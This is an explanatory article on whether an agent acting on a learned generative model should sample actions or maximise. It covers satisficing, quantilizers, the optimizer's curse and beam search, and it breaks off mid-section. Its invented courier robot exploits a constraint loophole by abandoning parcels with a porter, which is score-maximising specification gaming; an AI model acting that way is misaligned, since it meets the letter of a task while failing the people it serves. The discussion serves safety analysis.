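# Sampling versus maximising when an agent acts on a learned generative model

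## From a learned model to a choice of action

A generative model is a learned probability distribution from which a computer can draw whole outputs, such as texts, images, plans or robot movements. A language model, the familiar example, assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. A model trained in the same way on records of what people or machines did in some setting is a distribution over courses of action, in which common plans have a high probability, odd ones a low probability, and nonsense almost none.

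An agent with such a model still needs a rule for choosing what to do. It can draw a plan at random, with each plan's chance proportional to its probability under the model. It can take the single most probable plan. Or it can score plans by a separate measure and take the one with the highest score. These rules can produce very different behaviour from the same model, and researchers in statistics, decision theory and AI safety disagree about which is wiser when the model or the scores contain mistakes.

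Much of the disagreement goes back to what the probabilities mean. They describe what is usual in the records. A plan can be common because it works well, because it is easy, or because whoever produced the records was cutting corners, and the probability alone does not tell these apart. The usual remedy is to start from the base distribution, meaning the model's distribution over actions before any constraint or score comes in, and then adjust it towards what people want. ("Action" here covers a whole plan as well as a single step.)

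### Constraints and scores

Conditioning is the simplest adjustment. It discards every possibility that violates a constraint and rescales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a, C for the set of actions that meet the constraints, and p(C) for the total base probability of that set. Then

p(a | C) = p(a) / p(C) if a is in C, and 0 if it is not.

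Conditioning leaves the relative odds of the permitted plans unchanged, so a permitted plan that was four times as probable as another remains four times as probable.

A constraint of this sort is hard: an action passes or fails. Often people have something graded instead, a score, which is a number that a reward model or a utility function gives to an action. (A reward model is a model trained to predict how people would rate an output.) The score is usually a proxy for what people want. Exponential tilting uses it to reweight the base distribution without discarding anything:

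p_β(a) = p(a) × exp(β × s(a)) / Z,

where s(a) is the score of action a and Z is the sum of p(a) × exp(β × s(a)) over all actions, which makes the total one. The number β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 the base distribution comes back unchanged. At β = 1 each extra point of score multiplies an action's odds against another by about 2.7, and at β = 3 by about 20. As β grows without limit, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring actions that the model considers possible at all.

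Conditioning is a limiting case of tilting. If every action that satisfies the constraints scores 1 and every other action scores 0, the tilted distribution approaches the posterior from conditioning as β grows. At any finite β, tilting only makes forbidden actions less likely, whereas conditioning rules them out. Neither method can raise the probability of an action that has a base probability of zero.

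### Drawing an action and maximising

Sampling means drawing an action at random, in proportion to its probability under the posterior or the tilted distribution. "Maximising" can refer to at least three procedures that use different numbers.

MAP selection, short for maximum a posteriori selection, takes the single most probable action under the posterior: the a with the largest p(a | C). It needs no score. A score-maximiser takes the a with the largest s(a), and here the base distribution drops out of the choice, except where it limits which candidates the system looks at. An expected-utility maximiser needs two further ingredients, a utility U(o) for every outcome o and a probability P(o | a) that action a leads to that outcome. It takes the action with the largest value of

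EU(a) = the sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o).

One learned model may supply both p(a) and P(o | a), so they are easy to confuse. The base probability p(a) measures how usual an action is, while P(o | a) measures how likely an outcome is once the action is taken. MAP selection depends on how usual the action is and ignores how much anyone values the result. Expected-utility maximisation depends on the value of the likely outcomes and ignores p(a), so it judges a plan nobody has tried by the same standard as one everybody uses.

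Statisticians also treat sampling and MAP selection as separate tasks. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation by Search in Probabilistic Programs* (2015) says that inference in a probabilistic program aims to find the whole distribution of the program's output, usually by random sampling with Monte Carlo methods. It addresses MAP inference separately.

### A courier robot

An invented example shows how the rules can lead to very different actions. A robot has to deliver a parcel to a recipient in a large building by noon. Its generative model comes from the logs of other robots. An engineer wrote its constraints, which require the robot to hand over the parcel at the recipient's address before noon. Leaving the parcel with the porter in the lobby satisfies these constraints, but the porter in this building does not pass parcels on, so the recipient never gets it.

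| Plans | Base probability | Meets the constraints as written? | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| 60 ordinary on-time routes | 0.01 each, 0.60 together | Yes | 1.5625% each, 93.75% together |
| Leaving the parcel with the porter | 0.04 | Yes | 6.25% |
| Late routes | 0.06 together | No | 0 |

The plans that satisfy the constraints have a total probability of 0.64, so conditioning divides each of their probabilities by 0.64. The porter plan then has a posterior probability of 6.25%, four times that of any single ordinary route, so MAP selection always chooses it. Sampling chooses an ordinary route 93.75% of the time. Over a thousand parcels, the MAP robot abandons all of them in the lobby, while the sampling robot delivers about 938 and abandons about 62.

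A score-maximiser's choice depends on the score. Suppose the score counts the minutes between noon and when the robot closes the job. The lobby is nearer than any recipient's door, so the porter plan scores highest and the score-maximiser picks it too, regardless of its base probability. An expected-utility maximiser with the right utility takes the smoothest ordinary route instead. Suppose the utility is 1 when an undamaged parcel reaches the recipient and 0 otherwise, and that the ordinary routes deliver undamaged parcels 95% of the time on average while the smoothest one manages 99%. The maximiser then gets an expected utility of 0.99, while the sampler gets 0.9375 × 0.95, or about 0.89.

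That result holds in general because a sampler's expected utility is an average over the actions it might draw, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So sampling never beats expected-utility maximisation when the utilities and outcome probabilities are correct and computation is not a constraint. Any argument for sampling has to depend on errors in the utilities or probabilities, or on the computation needed to find the maximum.

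Sampling does better in the courier example because the example was built to make a loophole the most probable plan and spread the good plans over sixty less probable routes. If the roles were swapped, so that the 0.04 plan was a well-tested route to the recipient's door and the sixty 0.01 plans were ways of dumping the parcel on somebody else, MAP selection would always deliver and sampling would fail 93.75% of the time. Which arrangement is more common in real models is an empirical question that a toy example can't settle.

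MAP selection compares individual plans, so its result depends on how finely they are divided. If the sixty routes count as a single option, "take an ordinary route", that option has 93.75% of the posterior, so MAP selection picks it and the parcel arrives. Regrouping doesn't change the chance of sampling an ordinary route, because the routes have the same total probability whether they are listed separately or together. Long texts and detailed trajectories divide plans very finely, so the probability of a single plan is a poor guide to the total probability of plans of its kind.

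### Where the ideas came from

Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. He was thinking of people and organisations, which rarely have the information or time to compare every alternative. A satisficer sets a standard, considers options as they turn up, and stops when one meets it.

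Simon's idea doesn't specify the order in which an agent considers its options, and the order matters a good deal. If the courier draws options at random from its base distribution and takes the first that meets the constraints, it will take an ordinary route 93.75% of the time, exactly as if it had sampled from the posterior. If it considers options from most to least probable, it will reject staying put and then accept the porter plan, as MAP selection would. Both procedures satisfice, so the case for sampling also needs a reason to prefer a random draw from the acceptable options over the most probable of them.

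Planning as inference supplied the mathematics for treating a choice of action as a draw from a posterior. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, describe it as an extension of Bayesian inference to future observations. Ordinary Bayesian inference updates a distribution on facts already observed, as when a doctor revises the probabilities of several diseases after a blood test. In planning as inference, the goal takes the place of the test result, and the update yields a distribution over what the agent might do to reach it. The prevailing version applies exponential tilting with β = 1 to policies, which are rules that map an agent's beliefs about its situation to actions. A policy's posterior probability is then proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its expected total reward.

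Tolpin and Dobkin add that the most probable policy under this formula is the one with the highest expected reward, which is true when the prior is flat, so that every policy starts out equally probable, but not in general. A learned model's prior is never flat, because the purpose of learning is to make some plans more probable than others. The peak of a tilted distribution is the action with the largest value of log p(a) + β × s(a), so a high enough base probability can make up for a poor score. If the courier's plans score 1 for meeting the constraints and 0 for failing, and β = 1, staying put has about 14% of the probability and the porter plan about 5%. The peak is therefore staying put, which scores 0, and it moves to the porter plan only when β passes about 2. Sampling at β = 1 already gives an ordinary route about 78% of the time.

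The same paper has a sharper complaint about the approach: a rational agent should maximise expected utility, so why would it choose at random? Its example is a fable. Bob and Alice want to meet, Bob has left his phone at home, and there are two bars. Each of them goes to the first bar 55% of the time out of habit. Conditioning Alice's choice on meeting Bob raises her probability of going to the first bar to

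0.55 × 0.55 / (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), or about 60%.

But if Alice wants to meet Bob and knows that he favours the first bar, she should go there every time. Sampling from the posterior gives her about a 51% chance of finding him, compared with 55% if she always goes to the first bar. The loss is small, but Alice's model is correct, so she gains nothing by sampling. Tolpin and Dobkin trace the mistake partly to conditioning on a future event as though Alice had already observed it.

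They speculate that random choice can sometimes reflect a preference for variety rather than a failed attempt to maximise. In their example, Bob eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and he would be less happy with eggs every day. On their account, Bob prefers the mixture itself, so calling it suboptimal misrepresents his preferences. This explanation is reasonable for Bob, but it does not apply to the courier, because nobody wants variety in how a parcel arrives. If the courier should sample, the reason has to be distrust of the plan it ranks highest.

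Probabilistic programming made such models practical to build. Researchers write statistical models as computer programs that make random choices as they run. *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025) lists examples that include models of Covid-19, the Large Hadron Collider and human cognition. A trace records the random choices made in one run. Its probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of those choices and the likelihood of whatever the programmer has declared as observed. If the programmer declares the goal as observed, general-purpose inference software will return plans that fit it. Vikash Mansinghka's doctoral thesis, one of the works that set out the programming side of this approach, came up in an argument about dangerous AI.

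That argument began with Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which criticised scenarios where an AI told to make people happy does something monstrous, such as putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that these scenarios assume one kind of design, in which explicit goal statements and an expected-utility function drive everything and the system always treats its own conclusions as correct. He proposed "swarm relaxation" instead, where many weak constraints interact until the system settles into a state that roughly satisfies them all, so that no single badly worded goal could wreck the whole. Nobody had built a complete system of this kind, but Loosemore cited the human mind as evidence that one could work.

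He later posted a reworked version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. One commenter tried to translate swarm relaxation into probabilistic programs by adding a variable for the agent's own action and a weak constraint that the outcome be good, then running inference. The commenter doubted that this differed much from giving the system a world model and a utility function and favouring actions with high expected utility. Another commenter then recommended Mansinghka's thesis and made the proposal at issue here, which was to learn the models with probabilistic programming, condition them on the constraints people mean to enforce, and sample actions from the conditioned models. The samples should be very likely to be "good enough" and very unlikely to be bad. The commenter's reason for sampling, rather than taking the MAP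 action or an expected action, was that modelling already involves the assumption that the peak of the probability density need not be an optimum in the real world.

One respondent accepted the idea as a way to build a "fuzzy satisficer" and asked how to keep such a planner from "wishful thinking", the tendency to pick a gamble and infer that it will succeed. The respondent also asked how to plan over many steps without nesting one inference inside another at every step.

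The proposal was a few sentences in a comment thread, with no proof or experiment to support it. Its premise is reasonable, since a peak in a distribution over usual plans can easily be a bad plan. Its promise that bad actions will be very unlikely is less secure. The chance of drawing a bad plan is the base probability of the bad plans that meet the constraints, divided by the base probability of all the plans that do. For the courier, that is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. Suppose the engineer brings the deadline forward, so that only six of the sixty ordinary routes still meet it, while the porter plan is quick enough to remain permitted. The permitted plans then hold 0.10 of the base distribution, and the sampler leaves the parcel with the porter 40% of the time. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted plan by 1 / p(C), so a stricter constraint makes a bad plan more likely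 to be drawn unless it rules that plan out. Quantilizers limit this multiplier in advance by sampling from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution, ranked by score.

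## The case for choosing the best-scoring action

The argument for maximising rests on the theorem behind the courier result, that an average cannot exceed its largest member. Writing it out also shows how much a lottery loses. Let π be any lottery over actions, which gives action a the probability π(a), and let a* be an action with the highest expected utility. The lottery's expected utility is

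EU(π) = the sum over actions of π(a) × EU(a).

No EU(a) is larger than EU(a*), so neither is this average. The shortfall is

EU(a*) − EU(π) = the sum over actions of π(a) × [EU(a*) − EU(a)],

which is zero only when the lottery puts all its probability on actions that tie for best. Drawing from a posterior or from a tilted distribution is a lottery of this kind, so the theorem covers both.

LaValle (2020), in *Randomized Strategies*, gives the same proof for planning problems, minimising costs instead of maximising utilities. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, generalises the result by explaining that randomising can never be strictly better if the value of a mixture of two options is at most the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Expected utility meets this condition because the mixture's value always equals that average. Anyone who thinks randomising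 is strictly better therefore has to value lotteries in some other way, or deny that the agent can calculate the expectation.

The theorem compares actions by the agent's own probabilities and utilities, so even an agent with mistaken beliefs expects no gain from a lottery. A maximiser can also include doubts about its model in those probabilities, which answers the objection that real agents are too unsure of their models to settle on one action. Suppose the courier robot thinks it 90% likely that the porter passes parcels on. Leaving the parcel in the lobby then has an expected utility of 0.90, while the smoothest ordinary route still has 0.99, so the maximiser takes that route. Sampling from the posterior has an expected utility of 0.9375 × 0.95 + 0.0625 × 0.90, or about 0.95. A modest doubt about the porter is enough to make the maximiser avoid the lobby altogether, but the sampler still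 leaves one parcel in sixteen there.

### Probability matching

A standard example from psychology shows how sampling can win less often than choosing the best action. One button wins on 70% of trials and another on 30%, so pressing the first every time wins 70% of the time. Some people instead press each button in about the same proportion as it wins, a habit called probability matching, and win on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* sets out this calculation.

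When there are two options and the likelier one is right with probability p, matching lowers the success rate by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with maximising. This loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75, so the 70/30 example is close to the maximum for two options. With more options, the loss can be larger. If one answer is right half the time and fifty others are right 1% of the time each, always giving the first answer succeeds 50% of the time, while matching succeeds 25.5% of the time.

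People do something like this even when they are paid to guess correctly. In *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008), the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on experiments in which subjects guessed the colour of the next card in a random sequence. Subjects who earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials chose the more common event 76% of the time. At that rate, they would be right about 60% of the time with a deck that was 70% blue. Researchers still dispute how common strict matching is, and *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes it largely to people still exploring, which makes sense only while the odds are unknown.

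Matching is the same as posterior sampling. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* defines it as responding in proportion to the posterior probability of each hypothesis. In that paper, the posterior is the probability that an answer is right, whereas a generative model's posterior reflects how common a plan is. The example therefore supports expected-utility maximisation in general, but supports MAP selection only where the common plans are also the good ones.

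### Audits, rare accidents and missing constraints

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action should be easier to check than one that samples. An auditor with the same candidates and scores can repeat the choice and confirm that no rejected candidate scored higher, and a single run shows what the agent does in a given situation. A sampler needs more testing. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful in that situation, a tester who runs it a thousand times has a 37% chance of never seeing the harm. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without harm to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a thousand.

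Maximising is less of an advantage for repeatability than it looks, because an auditor can also replay a sampler's draw if the operator logs the random seed. Maximisers also repeat themselves less reliably than the theory suggests. *Generation*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, points out that in large distributed systems, a language model that always takes the most probable next word does not always return the same text given the same prompt. Different code on the processors rounds low-precision numbers differently, and these small differences compound.

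Rare accidents are a more serious worry because their chances accumulate. If a sampler has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a harmful action on each decision, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one over a thousand decisions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore asks for a base distribution that people can sample from many times without getting a bad output, but says that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. An expected-utility maximiser avoids the harmful action whenever its estimates rank some alternative higher, but takes it every time if they rank it first.

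People who prefer sampling often complain that optimisers push whatever their objective leaves out to an extreme. One commenter who made this complaint, in an online argument about charity and social policy, recommended drawing solutions at random, with better odds for those that better meet the constraints. A critic replied that the problem was the missing constraint, which sampling did not supply: "There's no morality from randomness!" The critic said that someone who wants to reduce the damage done by blindness has many acceptable options and wants a good one, and that the proposal seemed to amount to picking five charities at random from a list of those with "blind" in their names. The critic preferred to keep adding constraints until the solution was satisfactory. In the courier's case, requiring the recipient's signature rules out the porter plan for both the sampler and the maximiser,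 while the sampler without that rule still leaves 6% of parcels in the lobby.

The commenter answered that optimisation discards people's subconscious constraints by default, which makes it mostly useless when nobody can write down the whole objective. As the critic understood the proposal, people would judge a population of sampled candidates themselves, instead of receiving only the one a machine had ranked first. This is a real advantage, because a varied set of candidates gives people a chance to notice a constraint they forgot to state, whereas the top ten by a faulty score may all share the same fault. But people have to make the correction, so an agent that draws one plan and carries it out gets only the protection that its base distribution happens to provide.

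### Searching for the maximum

Maximising is also hard to carry out. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can produce about 10^94 different twenty-word texts, far too many to list, so practical maximisers approximate. Sampling a text, by contrast, takes a single run of the model per word.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step. It takes no more computation than sampling, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

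Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends every partial text it holds, ranks the extensions, and keeps the best b, where b is the width of the beam. A beam of width two keeps both A and B in the example and finds the better text. On longer texts, beam search can still miss the best-scoring one, because it never returns to a partial text it has dropped.

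Tree search treats partial plans as the branches of a tree. It uses a score to estimate how promising each branch is, explores the promising ones further, and can return to an earlier branch if the estimates change. If the score comes from a reward model, the search favours plans with high scores rather than high probability. Randomness can be useful even when an agent aims to maximise. Icard notes that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at championship level, randomises its decision about which moves to explore.

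### Beam search with a probability threshold

He, Cheng and colleagues (September 2026) describe their result in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* as the first guarantee for how beam search in language models improves with more computation. They assume that the search cannot read the model's probabilities directly, so it estimates them by drawing N next tokens (words or parts of words) after each partial answer and counting how often each token appears. The search ranks the partial answers by estimated probability, and a reward model chooses among the complete answers that remain.

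Counting greatly overestimates the probability of very rare tokens that happen to be drawn. A token that turns up once in 150 draws gets an estimated probability of 1/150, however rare it really is. He and colleagues construct a case in which this error makes the search fail. With one choice of numbers, the right token has a 2% chance at each of the first two steps, so the right pair has a probability of 1 in 2,500. The wrong first tokens are each very rare, but each has two possible continuations with a 50% chance apiece. After 150 draws at each step, a wrong pair has an estimated probability of about 1 in 300, and wrong pairs push the right one out of the beam.

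Their first theorem generalises this. It assumes the right token has a probability of 1/C at each step, with C at least 50. There is a case in which plain beam search loses the best answer at least half the time if N is at most C²/16 and the beam's width is between 2 and N/2. The case requires a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is more than six million tokens when C is 50. Real language models have far smaller vocabularies, so the theorem shows how badly plain beam search can fail but not how often it does.

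The remedy is confidence-filtered beam search, which discards every next token whose estimated probability falls below a threshold before it ranks the rest. The second theorem implies that the number of draws then needs to grow only about in proportion to C, instead of C², for a fixed length of answer and a fixed accuracy. It makes three assumptions:

- The reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers is limited.
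- One answer is uniquely best, and the reward model's error on that answer is limited too.
- After any number of tokens t, the beginning of the best answer is at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other beginning of the same length, for some κ above zero.

The condition on beginnings is very strong. Applied to two beginnings that differ only in their last token, it implies that the right token is the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would find the best answer by itself. The filter corrects estimation errors in problems where the most probable answer is already the best one. He and colleagues also prove that without the condition, there is a case in which a beam of width one loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many draws it makes.

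Even with all three assumptions, the guarantee is loose. It limits the expected loss of reward to the chance of losing the best answer during the search, plus the reward model's error on that answer, plus

2 × √(ε² / p*),

where ε² is the limit on the reward model's average squared error and p* is the model's probability for the whole best answer. Extra draws do not reduce this last term. In the hardest of the paper's simulations p* was 1% and ε² was 0.01, which makes the term 2, although rewards run only from 0 to 1. The theorem's threshold also sits just below the right token's true probability, which a real system does not know.

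In practice, the researchers discard tokens that appear less than 0.3 times as often as the most frequent one. They tested this rule on 500 matrix-multiplication problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. Filtered beam search of width two solved 38.8% of them, against 37.2% for plain beam search and 33.2% for drawing complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The gain over plain beam search is eight problems, too few to mean much. At width eight, plain beam search solved 53.6%. Filtering with a threshold of 0.15 raised this to 55.0%, but a threshold of 0.3 lowered it to 48.0% and a threshold of 0.9 lowered it to 30.0%.

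The filter is nonetheless a concession by defenders of search. They restrict the candidates to those to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability, because the estimates that the search maximises are least reliable for rare tokens.

### What the case assumes

The proof that randomising cannot help assumes that an action has the same value whether the agent chose it deliberately or at random. This assumption fails against an opponent who can predict the agent. In Icard's example, a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent learns the strategy before moving should play each move a third of the time, since any fixed move loses. Worst-case reasoning, which judges a rule by how well it does in the worst possible situation, can favour randomising for a similar reason.

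The agent must also be able to adapt each choice to its circumstances. Suppose two identical copies of a program, with identical inputs, win a prize only if they give different answers. Any deterministic program loses, while one that flips a coin wins half the time. Limited memory creates a related exception. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that for any finite memory size there are learning problems on which every deterministic rule with that much memory does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised rule with only two memory states is almost always right.

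Philosophers disagree about how far such exceptions extend. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences. Icard accepts limited memory as a reason to randomise, and adds that an agent unsure of what to do should randomise if the best-looking option it knows of involves randomising. The second reason could apply to an agent with a learned model, which can sample a plan with little computation but may have no feasible way to find the best one.

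The rest of the case depends on the utilities and probabilities. The theorem holds whatever their values, so it does not protect against a bad objective. An agent's expected utility can reflect a doubt only if its model includes the possibility in question. The courier avoids the lobby if it thinks the porter is 90% likely to pass the parcel on. But if its model treats handing the parcel to the porter as delivery, the lobby has an expected utility of 1 and the smoothest route has 0.99, so the maximiser leaves every parcel with the porter.

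## The case for sampling an acceptable action

The arguments for sampling are that maximising can rely on misleading numbers and can require searches that take a lot of compute. Some of these arguments count only against MAP selection, not against other kinds of maximising.

### A peak can be unrepresentative

Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so 100 tosses give exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time, and between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time. Someone who repeated the 100 tosses a billion times would almost certainly never see 100 heads.

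Information theorists call the large group of individually improbable outcomes that together hold nearly all the probability the "typical set". If a coin biased towards heads is flipped many times, all heads is the most probable single sequence, but it lies outside the typical set. Long plans can have the same structure. If each of a hundred steps has a common version and a less common one, the model may almost never produce the plan that uses the common version every time.

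The choice between sampling and maximising matters for safety because people learn about a model by watching what it ordinarily does. An engineer who has seen thousands of harmless runs has good evidence about the next random draw, because it comes from the same distribution. The engineer has much weaker evidence about the most probable plan, which has probably never appeared in those runs.

However, an unrepresentative plan is not necessarily bad. If heads means doing a step correctly and tails means making a mistake, the all-heads plan has no mistakes, while a typical sample has about 40. But if heads means waiting another minute and tails means moving on, a courier following the all-heads plan never leaves its charging point.

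### Peaks that move with the units

MAP selection has another problem when a plan includes a continuous quantity, such as how long the courier robot should wait at a locked door. No exact waiting time has a probability above zero, so the model gives a probability density (probability per unit of time), and MAP selection picks the time with the highest density. Measuring time on a nonlinear scale can change which waiting time is picked, because the new scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others.

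Suppose the waiting time is log-normal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which means that the logarithm of the time in minutes follows a standard normal distribution. The density per minute at x minutes is proportional to

exp(−(ln x)² / 2) / x,

which peaks where ln x = −1, at about 0.37 minutes or 22 seconds. An engineer who builds the same model in log-minutes drops the division by x, and the peak moves to ln x = 0, or one minute. A third engineer might record the number of waits that would fit into a minute, and the peak on that scale corresponds to 2.7 minutes. All three models agree about the chance of every range of times. Each gives a 51% chance of waiting between half a minute and two minutes, for example, so the sampled waits follow the same distribution whichever scale the engineer used.

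Switching from minutes to seconds doesn't change which wait is at the peak, because it stretches the whole range equally. An expected-utility maximiser also avoids the problem, because a one-minute wait has the same expected utility on any scale. The courier could also keep a fixed rule by always waiting the median time, which is one minute on all three scales. The example therefore counts against choosing the peak of a density, and a designer can avoid doing that without choosing at random.

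### Selecting for error

An expected-utility maximiser usually has only an estimate of each plan's expected utility, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It is similar to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

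Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let v(a) be the true value of option a and e(a) an estimate that is correct on average. Let a* be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

e(a*) − v(a*) ≥ e(a*) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no true value exceeds v(b), and the second because no estimate exceeds e(a*). The last expression averages zero because b does not depend on the estimates. The agent's overestimate of its own choice therefore averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to have any particular distribution.

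The size of the effect depends on how many options the agent compares. If n options are equally good and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the winner's average overestimate is

n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It gives 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, in units of one standard deviation of the error. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts it at about 4.9 for a million. For an option drawn without regard to the estimates, the average is zero however many there are.

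Plans with several steps can accumulate these errors. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the agent then picks whichever of two options looks better. Averaging the winning estimates overvalues the tree. If a plan's value is the sum of ten such choices between equally good options, each with independent errors of one unit, the agent overrates the plan by about 5.6 units on average.

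But as Gelman stresses, an agent can overrate its choice without choosing badly. When all the options are equally good, the maximiser does as well as the sampler, though it gets less than it estimated. When the options differ, choosing by noisy estimates still helps. Take three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same unit errors. The maximiser picks the best one 73% of the time and gets an average true value of about 0.68, while picking one of the three at random gets an average of 0. The maximiser overrates its choice by 0.54 on average, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article, which had given 0.22.

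Maximising can lead to worse choices when the agent knows some options much less well than others. Suppose the courier has one tested route, which it correctly values at 1, and a hundred untested routes that are worth 0, with independent unit errors in their estimates. At least one untested route will almost certainly look better than the tested one, so the maximiser takes an untested route and gets 0. An agent that picks uniformly among all 101 routes averages about 0.01. If the base distribution gives the tested route a probability of 90%, an agent that samples from it averages 0.9. Choosing at random barely helps by itself, and the sampler does well only because the robots in the logs favoured the tested route.

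Smith and Winkler propose a remedy that keeps the maximiser. The agent should treat its estimates sceptically by combining them with prior beliefs, and then choose the option with the highest corrected value. Suppose the courier starts from the belief that untested routes are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule then multiplies each untested estimate by

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

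The estimate for the best of a hundred, 2.51 on average, shrinks to about 0.5, so the courier takes the tested route and gets 1, which is more than the sampler gets. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior beliefs and the size of the errors. That is often hard for a learned score, especially one that nobody has checked on the kind of plan that scores highest.

Errors that affect every option alike matter less than independent errors. In an example from the original article, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, this falls to 50% and the average overestimate disappears. A reward model that adds half a point to every plan does not change their ranking.

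Loopholes differ because they raise the score of only one kind of plan. The courier's score is too high for every plan that ends in the lobby, and those errors do not average out. Prior scepticism helps only if somebody suspects lobby plans in particular. Sampling helps without that suspicion, as long as lobby plans are rare among those that meet the constraints. A quantilizer still ranks plans by score before it samples, so it keeps some of the selection error.

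### The least committed way to be good enough

Exponential tilting can also describe an agent that satisfices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it while modelling people whose choices are good but imperfect, so that a robot can work out what those people want. Suppose that an observer knows only that an agent's average score is m, which the agent regards as good enough. Many lotteries over actions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that assumes least beyond the stated average, by maximising

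H(π) = − the sum over actions of π(a) × log π(a).

Entropy is highest when all the actions are equally probable and zero when one action is certain. To maximise it while holding the average score at m and the total probability at one, attach a multiplier β to the first condition and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

−log π(a) − 1 + β × s(a) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives a distribution proportional to exp(β × s(a)), which is an exponential tilting of a flat base distribution. The standard m determines β, and a more demanding standard gives a larger β. If m equals the highest possible score, β becomes infinite and the agent maximises the score.

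For example, suppose 10 of a hundred plans score 1 and the other 90 score 0, and that an average of 0.8 is good enough. Then

10 × exp(β) / (10 × exp(β) + 90) = 0.8,

so exp(β) = 36 and β is about 3.6. Each successful plan has a probability of 8%, and each failing plan about 0.22%.

This agent still picks a failing plan 20% of the time. Simon's satisficer would reject all such plans, because its standard applies to each option it considers, not just to the average. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing is equivalent to this exponential rule, but that is true only if the standard applies to the average. If every action has to meet the standard, the lottery with the highest entropy gives equal probability to all the actions that pass and none to the rest, which is the same as conditioning a uniform base distribution on meeting the standard.

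The averaged version can also make the agent favour failing plans when the standard is low. A uniform draw from the hundred plans averages 0.1, so if m is 0.05, the formula makes β negative to bring the average down. Requiring an average of at least m, instead of exactly m, prevents this.

Entropy also depends on how the options are listed. A plan that appears in ten trivially different versions gets ten times the total probability of an equally good plan that appears once. Starting from a learned base distribution avoids this, provided that splitting a plan also splits its base probability. The agent then chooses the lottery that meets the required average while moving as little as possible from the base distribution. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, the sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a) / p(a)). The same derivation gives probabilities proportional to p(a) × exp(β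 × s(a)), which is the tilting formula with the base distribution included.

Even so, an observer can use the principle to predict an agent about which little else is known, but it gives the agent no reason to randomise. An agent that can identify one of the ten successful plans meets its standard by taking that plan every time.

### Protection against altered scores

A result from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, gives a reason to randomise. Designers often give the agent a bonus for the entropy of its choices, to keep its behaviour varied. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) shows that agents trained this way are robust to certain changes in the rewards and in how the world responds to actions.

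A single decision shows how the protection against altered rewards works. An agent assigns a probability to each of a hundred actions and samples one. An adversary who knows the probabilities, but not which action will be sampled, subtracts Δ(a) from each action's score. The average of exp(Δ(a)) over the hundred actions cannot exceed 2, and because each term grows exponentially with the size of the cut, large cuts use up much more of this limit than small ones. The adversary can take 4.6 points off one action if it leaves the rest alone, but only 0.7 points off every action at once.

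Working out the adversary's best attack gives the lowest average score that it can force:

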